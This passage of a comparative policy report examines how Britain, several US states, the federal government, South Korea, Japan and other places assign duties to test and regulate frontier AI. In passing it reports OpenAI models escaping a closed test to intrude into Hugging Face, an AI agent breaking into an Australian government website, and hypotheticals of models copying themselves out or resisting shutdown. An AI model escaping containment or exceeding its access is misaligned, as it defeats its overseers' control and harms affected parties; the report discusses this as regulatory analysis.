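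| Abuse of market power, and misleading sales | Competition and consumer law | Competition and Markets Authority | Power since October 2025 to set special rules for Google's search, including its AI summaries |

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site that turned photographs of people into fake nudes, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages and another £5,000 for not answering a request for information. The Act gave Ofcom a clear way to punish the age-check breach, which concerned children's access to pornography, but the injury to the people in the pictures was mainly a matter for criminal law. In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent.

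The Act was written for services on which people share or search for content, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time can fall outside it. The gap became clear in January 2026, when Ofcom could investigate X, where people spread Grok's sexual images, but said it could not investigate how xAI's separate Grok service created illegal ones. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that there were more than 3 million sexualised images and complained that the AI Security Institute's testing had not prevented them. She was right, but slightly unfair to the institute, which tests mainly for other dangers and can't block a product. According to eWeek, the institute was receiving models from three companies that summer, and xAI was not one of them.

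Parliament responded through the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Narayan told MPs that the Act lets ministers bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The change takes effect only when ministers use the power. The Act also makes it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. It lets authorised developers and charities test whether ordinary models can produce such images, which could otherwise be a crime. This testing provision is one of the few British safeguards against a present harm that applies to the model itself.

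The other regulators mostly deal with whoever uses an AI system. If software rejects a job applicant because of her race, she can bring a claim against the employer under the Equality Act, but she may never learn that software made the decision or why. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights says the problems with existing protections include the difficulty of tracing the cause of a harm and uncertainty about who is liable. The committee wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute, which is generally enthusiastic about AI, also thinks many regulators lack the money, powers and technical skill to deal with bias, privacy and misinformation.

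The government sees regulators partly as a way to speed up adoption. Answering a question about the institute's powers, Clark said that well-designed regulation could "fuel fast, wide and safe development". In January 2026 ministers wrote to the Bank of England about innovation with AI, and Breeden and Woods (2026) replied for the Bank and its regulatory arm in *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*. In a Lords debate that June, a peer who wanted the white paper's principles put into law cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgment that the government's approach was "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

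These laws sometimes apply to model developers. Data protection law applies to xAI if it processes British people's data, and OpenAI must obey consumer law when it sells ChatGPT in Britain. But the laws apply because these companies run services or hold data. A developer that only sold its model to other businesses would have few duties concerning what the model could do.

### Whether a test is a safeguard

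Testing reduces risk when someone acts on the results. By that standard, the British state has helped produce safeguards against catastrophe, because Anthropic rebuilt its filters and OpenAI changed its monitoring after the institute found weaknesses. The government's warning about cyberattacks also counts if it led even a few companies to repair their networks. Anyone who dismisses all this because no statute required it would also have to dismiss the developers' own frameworks, which no statute required either.

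But the institute's work is a safeguard only while others permit it. Anthropic can choose whether to follow its own framework, but the institute can't begin a test without permission. It is fair to say that Britain does much of the third job, testing, and through its findings a little of the first, writing. Britain does neither the second job nor the fourth. Developers still set the thresholds, and Britain is one of the nineteen jurisdictions in which Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to evaluate a model.

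This counts against the explanation from American law and politics, under which a British government with a majority would be expected to make rules when it wanted to. Labour had a majority and had promised the rules, so a country can evidently end up without a frontier law even when it has no divided legislature or powerful veto. American politics also affected the outcome, through the reported wish to stay close to Washington and the White House's request to the developers. Part of the American pattern may have spread to Britain because the companies are American.

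The inherited-mandate explanation fits better. It predicted a new body that tests by agreement but can't enforce anything, though it doesn't explain why Parliament has given that body no powers in three years. The evidence also supports the part of the expertise explanation about access, since the institute's specialists didn't lose any expertise between August and September 2026.

The drawback of this arrangement became clearer in November 2026, when the institute told Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A medicines regulator with the same doubts about a new drug could keep it off the market. Burnham phoned two of the companies' leaders,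 asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

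## Whether the split survives in the United States in 2026

The US Constitution did not change between 2023 and 2026, so if the country's institutions alone produced the split, the split should have lasted. At the start of 2025, no general American law on catastrophic AI risk was in force. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI developers, and federal officials have begun to examine new models before release.

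### Two state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Any covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A large developer must also review its safety framework every year and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

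New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, records that the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and for a later one from $30 million to $3 million.

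| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Agency with general power to write further rules | None | Department of Financial Services |
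| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and New York both require safety frameworks but leave the thresholds and most of the testing to developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Outsiders did help decide what companies must disclose. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53.

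New York may eventually go further. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, can write rules under the act. Those rules could specify what a framework must contain, which would give the office a share in writing it, or they could cover only matters such as forms and filing dates.

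Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's SB 53 deliberately lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and relies on public bodies to check what the companies report. Evidence from those reports should then help legislators write better rules. This approach is close to what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

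The law is weakest on checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company follows its framework, and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but it also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying it "does a little, not enough". Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" outside testing than a promise to do it, so the law gives developers some reason to write vaguely. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, whereas the EU could fine the same company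 at least €15 million.

California seems to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 by November 2026, when Singer, Bateman and colleagues described the state as still beginning to implement the law. They listed basic matters the state had yet to settle, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. New York cannot enforce its law until January.

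Illinois has enacted the third law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. The states are therefore copying one another's requirement that companies put their safety frameworks in writing.

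### Which harms a developer must report

SB 53 also shows how narrowly American legislators define catastrophe. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the events that developers must report in California and the EU. It proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, applies them to ten incidents, and uses the results to look for events that existing laws would miss.

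| Kind of harm | Reportable under SB 53 | Reportable under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | If it follows from theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control, or if a catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Any death or serious harm to a person's health |
| Damage to property | Over $1 billion in a single incident that meets the definition of catastrophe | Any serious harm to property or the environment |
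| Infrastructure | Only as part of a catastrophe | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Fundamental rights | No | Breach of EU law that protects them |
| Danger before anyone is hurt | If a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | In part, for breaches of fundamental rights |

If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and he does, his death could be a serious incident in the EU. It would probably not be a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because the chatbot was holding a conversation, as it was built to do, and nobody lost control of it. California deals with such deaths through a separate law on companion chatbots. The split therefore continues within California law, although the same legislature passed both statutes. New York has taken the same approach. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*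 (2026) records that its legislature adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident in place of an earlier one, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Exact numbers make SB 53 easier to apply but exclude a large range of harms below the thresholds. Gomez and colleagues describe a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm to some of them, but falls short of both 50 casualties and $1 billion. The European definition would cover more of these cases, but a developer cannot easily tell from its own data when harm to someone's health has become "serious", or which of the many EU laws on fundamental rights a model has helped to break.

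Both laws are poorly suited to detecting harms that accumulate. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image might be only moderately serious, but millions are more serious than that, and neither law requires a developer to count them together. European banks, by contrast, must combine IT failures that have the same cause when they decide whether to report. Schwab and colleagues, citing Gomez's work, add that neither law requires developers to report near misses.

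The OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 tests California's definition. Nobody died or was injured, so the only possible ground for a report was deception of the developer. The models broke out of a closed test without OpenAI's permission, but it is debatable whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI. SB 53 also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and this test was designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue either side, as they have in Europe. Such doubts matter because, as Gomez and colleagues explain, the developer usually sees the danger first and has the least incentive to report it.

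### The fight over preemption

Congress can preempt state law, meaning replace it with federal law. President Trump wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, and on 11 December 2025 he signed an order against those that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes how the order directs federal agencies to challenge such laws. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and states with burdensome laws risked losing some federal broadband money.

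The order cited one state law as an example of the problem. This was Colorado's act on AI discrimination, which the order said might force models to give false answers. The administration's first target was therefore a present-harm safeguard. But the order also asked for a draft federal statute that would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to what officials could propose to Congress. The Justice Department could still have sued over a child-safety law, though such a case would have been hard to defend politically.

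An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and this one did not discourage state legislators for long. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks. Colorado's legislature had already hesitated without federal pressure. Several months before Trump's order, it postponed the start of the state's discrimination act from February to June 2026.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on use or deployment (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It would also have "federalized"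 the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The draft would have had nearly the opposite effect to the December order. Colorado's requirement that employers take care when using hiring software would have survived because it governs how AI is used. Colorado's duties for the software's developer would have been harder to classify. The federal government would have taken over the regulation of catastrophic risk, since those laws govern how companies build models. The draft thus separated rules on models from rules on applications, and would have left present harms mostly to the states.

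This proposal did not last either. Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising it and narrowed the preemption, according to a press release that Capitol Releases reproduces. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised version. By December, none of the three leading frontier bills in Congress would have preempted stronger state laws.

### Federal testing without a federal law

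While Congress debated, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing models by agreement with developers, as it had since the Biden administration. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House, after a year of dismantling Biden's safety measures, was negotiating with the leading companies over new models. One reason was Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in April.

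In June, an executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They were also to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order gave CAISI no role. CAISI had just announced new testing agreements and then had to take the announcement down.

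According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models. That assurance became less convincing when the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, and when the White House asked in September for new models to go to American officials before British ones. Developers could still decline to take part, but they had seen that the government could order the suspension of a model it disliked.

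Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the administration has been running something like a licensing system without a law that establishes one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. These protections matter because when the test is secret and the standard is unwritten, it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political favour or punishment.

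In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force began work in the middle of the month and told developers to report incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It also reached an accord with the companies. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, but the accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

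OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and accepted January deadlines for standards on controlling models and for reviews by their boards (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). As with the White House commitments of 2023, nobody can sue the companies for breaking these promises. The deadlines make a failure easier to see, though, and the government could retaliate with export controls, which it had not used on a model in 2023. An auditor may still be reluctant to embarrass a developer that chooses and pays it.

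OpenAI has given a reason for government to do more of the testing. It says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that federal agencies have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no private company can replicate. OpenAI has an interest in this advice, since it would also gain from a single federal framework in place of many state laws, but a leading developer is still admitting that companies lack some of the knowledge needed to test for catastrophe.

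### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised Commerce parts of their June draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill adds the auditors and the federal regulator to what SB 53 already requires. Smaller developers would have lighter duties.

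The House sent the bill to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the Hugging Face intrusion, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

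Two rival proposals appeared in the autumn. On 19 November, the day Trahan issued her revised FRONTIER Act, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules" while their models hack other companies. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, stressed that states would still have room for their own safeguards. The SAFE AI Act's draft text and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both came out in early December.

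Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | What a model must satisfy | Who would test it | Party support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | Democratic sponsor; Obernolte has not joined the revised bill |
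| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards set by government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Democratic sponsor |

The SAFE AI Act would change the division of work most. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they might catch a dangerous model before an escape like OpenAI's. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so a victim like Hugging Face could sue the developer. Most of this would start only 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once.

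None of these bills is law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues regard the new bills as proof that opinion in Congress has moved, which seems fair. But American legislators have proposed strong frontier rules before, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows that a proposal may be a poor guide to the law that follows.

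### Public duties and private thresholds

The state laws support the view that public bodies are making developers' own documents mandatory. California required what the leading companies were already doing and added a few requirements they had not promised to meet, such as reporting to an emergency office and protecting whistleblowers. But if Anthropic or OpenAI raises the level of danger at which it will hold back a model, neither California's law nor, so far, New York's lets an official reject the change.

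The federal executive has moved further from the old pattern. Its agencies are writing their own test of hacking ability, and the Commerce Department has stopped a model, so government now does some of the writing, testing and enforcing of safeguards against cyber risk. The arrangement is fragile because it rests mostly on executive orders and informal pressure. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, and his successor could end the present scheme as quickly.

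Less has changed on present harms. States still write most of the rules, and neither the December order nor the June draft called for developers to take over that work. The order was meant to weaken some state protections, which would have left a gap unless Congress filled it.

These changes weaken the explanation from American law and politics, at least if it depends on fixed institutions. Congress remains blocked, much as that explanation predicts, but three states and the White House acted without it. The changes more likely came from new evidence of danger, including Mythos's discoveries and the July escape, and from company frameworks that a legislature could copy. The expertise explanation predicts the second cause.

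Federal action began with hacking partly because existing agencies already had mandates to deal with it. The National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency worked on computer attacks, so they could design a test for them. No agency had similar experience with models that escape human control, and the response to that danger so far has been a new task force and a voluntary accord. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, the government will set standards for both dangers. Until then, the only threshold that developers cannot change may be in the classified cyber test.

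## What legal structure predicts across twenty jurisdictions

The European Union has a horizontal statute (one law covering AI across all sectors) that binds the developers of the most capable models. The United States, China and the United Kingdom have no national law of that kind and have bound those developers only in part or not at all. Places with and without horizontal statutes also differ in whether they have frontier developers of their own, so this comparison alone cannot show whether legal structure decides who produces catastrophic-risk safeguards.

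### Statutes and home developers

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Two possible causes vary together, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects.

| | Has a horizontal statute | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosts frontier developers** | – | United States, China |
| **Hosts none** | EU, South Korea | United Kingdom |

No country that hosts frontier developers has a horizontal statute. One reason may be that governments hesitate to burden their own leading companies, while a government without such companies can regulate foreign ones with little harm to local industry. If so, the location of the developers explains both the statute and the safeguards. The history of the AI Act offers some support, since France and Germany argued for self-regulation when they had promising developers to protect.

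A country in the empty cell would help show whether a statute makes a difference by itself. China would move there if it passed the comprehensive AI law that its planners have promised. The frontier bills in the US Congress would not move the United States there, because they cover advanced models but not most other uses of AI.

Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Schwab and colleagues treat a place as a host if a developer with its headquarters there has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. They count Britain as a non-host. If Google DeepMind counted as British, Britain would be a host, like the United States and China, and the two causes would coincide in all five cases.

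Whether Britain counts as a host depends on what hosting is supposed to measure. If it measures legal power over the people who train models, Britain is a host, because Parliament has that power over a laboratory in London, whoever owns it. But Google DeepMind is American if hosting measures which government protects a company and expects its loyalty. The White House reasoned this way when it asked American developers to withhold models from British testers. Ownership probably explains more of what governments do, but Parliament cannot use distance as an excuse for not requiring a developer in its own capital to test its models.

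### Twenty places without a frontier developer

Comparing only jurisdictions that host no frontier developers removes hosting as a confounder. The study by Schwab and colleagues allows this comparison. It covers the EU, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Brazil, Chile, Peru and Canada in the Americas; Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models below the 10²⁶ line.

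Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

They found 101 documents, including statutes, guidance, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions. They also recorded 205 confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing. Claude models proposed the coding for about 80 per cent of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for all twenty places.

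The study leaves out defence and national security, which may contain some rules on catastrophic risk, as well as court rulings and companies' voluntary commitments. It counts a general law against discrimination only if that law addresses harms specific to general-purpose AI, so it measures present-harm safeguards poorly. The jurisdictions were chosen for variety, so the percentages do not describe the whole world. The study also favours the EU because some of its categories come from the EU AI Act.

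They identified six legal architectures, or ways of distributing rules among different kinds of document.

| Architecture | Clearest examples | Where the binding rules are |
|---|---|---|
| One AI statute with detailed rules beneath it | South Korea | The statute and its decree |
| Rules inherited from the EU | France, Germany | EU law |
| Many separate documents and no horizontal statute | United Kingdom, Australia | Laws for particular sectors |
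| A national strategy with a bill pending | Kenya, and partly Brazil | None in Kenya; criminal, court and election rules in Brazil |
| Binding rules for some sectors, with guidance for the rest | Taiwan, United Arab Emirates | Sector laws in Taiwan; data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone |
| A bill and nothing else | Chile, Nigeria | None |

Some places, including Japan, India and Canada, do not appear among the examples.

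### What a statute changes

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these 85, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Having a horizontal statute is a poor predictor of how much binding law a jurisdiction has, since Brazil and the United Kingdom have no such statute but more binding provisions than South Korea, which has one.

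Legal structure is a better predictor of whom the law reaches. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws that require providers of general-purpose models to assess their models' risks. They are also the only two that tie a duty to a property of the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it. Britain's 12 binding provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none binds the provider of a general-purpose model.

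The EU and South Korea differ less than the study's summary suggests. Schwab and colleagues write in the summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires a developer to evaluate its model, but in their detailed results they list Article 30 of South Korea's act as a binding evaluation rule that applies to the company that built the model.

Two cases are few, and governments may choose a horizontal statute only after they have decided to regulate developers. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all have pending horizontal bills that would bind developers. Australia may show that a narrower law can also bind them. In November 2026 its government announced plans for a law on frontier developers, with independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a new regulator (Kim, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*). OpenAI had told the government in September that an AI agent had broken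 into a government website. Australia had neither a frontier developer nor a horizontal statute, so the incident seems to have mattered more than the country's legal structure.

### Old institutions and rules on use

The documents in the study name 144 public bodies, and 113 of them (nearly four in five) are older than their AI task. This fits the inherited-mandate explanation well, but the share is partly what one would expect anywhere, because 53 of the 144 are ministries or departments and most new laws of any kind give work to an existing ministry.

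Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI can enforce anything: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has only been proposed in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the AI Office can act on the results. Britain's testing institute is therefore typical in lacking that power.

Existing regulators can act faster because they already have organizations to supervise. All five financial documents in the study are guidance, but the researchers rated 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable because a bank that ignores its supervisor can expect problems at the next inspection. But an existing duty applied to AI still takes effect only in the situations it was written for. If a bank's AI agent copied itself to an outside server without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious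 payment, the bank might not have to report it to anyone.

Old mandates also favour rules about conduct. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on use are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capability. Police can enforce a ban on making sexual images of someone once the victim complains, but a ban on models that resist being shut down requires somebody to test each model before release. No prohibition in the study sets a capability threshold for when it applies.

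### Where catastrophic risks appear

Of the provisions on risk assessment, 21 mention fundamental rights, 11 mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 11 mention loss of control. Schwab and colleagues conclude that catastrophic risks appear only where rules apply to models before release or where a public authority monitors them.

| Risk | Provisions | Apply before release | Assigned to a public authority |
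|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 11 | 6, of which 5 in the EU | 3 |
| Loss of control | 11 | 5, all in the EU | 4 |

This pattern makes sense because people who write rules for a bank or a court consider what could go wrong there, and that doesn't include the creation of a new pathogen. Whether a model can help make one depends on the model itself, so the question comes up when someone examines the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Causation could also run the other way, since governments that already worry about weapons may decide to regulate or monitor models for that reason.

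The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The word "only" in the conclusion is too strong, because the two groups account for 9 of the 11 provisions on each risk. The EU also supplies 10 of the 11 provisions that apply before release, so that half of the finding largely describes one legal system.

The Australian state of New South Wales is a partial exception. Its agencies must use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. A government that uses AI can evidently check for loss of control without regulating any developer.

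### South Korea's horizontal statute

If horizontal statutes led governments to address catastrophic risk, South Korea should be a clear example, because it chose to write such a statute without being bound by EU law. The act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties, on transparency, the safety of frontier models, and "high-impact" systems in sensitive areas. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* places the safety duties in Article 32 and those on high-impact systems in Articles 33 to 35, and says a single system can fall under both.

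Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and operates a system, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science minister. Kim explains that these duties apply only to a system that meets three conditions: it used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, it uses the most advanced technology, and it threatens a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside Article 32. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could also fall outside it if its technology was no longer among the most advanced.

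Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the threshold reflected an American national security memorandum and that, by the ministry's estimate, no model in the world yet met it.

South Korea's legislators did not name any catastrophic risk in the act. Schwab and colleagues found that its provisions concern risk in general, as well as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. A careful company would probably test whether its models help with weapons anyway, but the act does not require it. Officials have supplied some of the procedure in a draft notice on assessing and reducing risks, managing incidents and meeting reporting deadlines, which Baker Botts describes in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

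The duties on high-impact systems are more concrete. A company must have a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of what it did to make the system safe, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

Some South Korean legislators see the gap too. In August 2026, ten of them proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argued that the current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Another group wanted to extend the high-impact duties to AI that assigns work and manages staff.

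The country's AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (Kim, 2026). The committee made an exception for defence and national security, which the act does not cover. If officials treat AI-aided weapons as a security matter, the safeguard against them could end up in a separate law.

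South Korea's duties on frontier models and high-impact systems are compulsory, but the government has not yet enforced either set. It promised at least a year without investigations or penalties (Asia News Network, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Ten months into that period, a lawyer told an audience in Seoul that it was still unclear which companies had which duties, and that people harmed by an AI agent had no proper way to get compensation (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

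South Korea's experience suggests that a horizontal statute can apply to developers without requiring them to look for catastrophic risks, while California's SB 53 addresses such risks without being horizontal. Which dangers a law lists seems to depend on who drafts it and what worries them.

South Korea may also become the missing case of a host with a horizontal statute. Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential AI council, wants the country to build its own AI and narrow the gap with the frontier (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push*). If a South Korean company succeeds, the science ministry will have to decide how strictly to enforce Article 32 against it.

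### Guidance that compels in Japan

Japan has passed a law to promote AI, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding provision there on general-purpose AI. They found 25 provisions in guidance and strategy documents, and companies must follow some of the guidance if they want to sell to the government. Under a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, suppliers complete check sheets, and their systems must pass checks before release and again after a major update to the model. Companies that sell only to the public don't have to meet these requirements.

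An expert the researchers interviewed said that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was government guidance on screening telecoms suppliers on national security grounds. It named no company, but everybody knew which supplier the government meant.

This is one anonymous person's account, though reports from two other countries are similar. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites began identifying themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although industry resisted at first.

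Guidance can work like law when a known penalty backs it. In Japan and the Emirates, the body that issues the guidance also controls a contract or licence that the company wants. China's internet regulator has similar power over chatbot companies, but there is no known case of it using that power to enforce the state's advice about weapons or loss of control. Japan is therefore a weak precedent for the claim that China's advice on catastrophic risk is binding in practice.

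Japan also has limited power over developers. A ministry can refuse to buy a model, but it can't inspect one during training or stop its sale to others. Japan's safety institute, like Britain's, tests models by agreement and has no power over their developers.

### An assessment that includes the host countries

Qiao and colleagues covered 24 countries in their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference. Schwab and colleagues also studied 13 of them, and the other 11 include the United States and China. The writing group came from three Chinese research institutions and the Conference, though one of the three project leaders works at the University of Cambridge. The report does not say who funds the Conference.

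The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They used the answers to grade 22 indicators on five tiers, from S (highest) to D, and treated S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". They published no overall scores or rankings, which limits any incentive to favor China.

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
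|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification | More than 40 per cent |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40 per cent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

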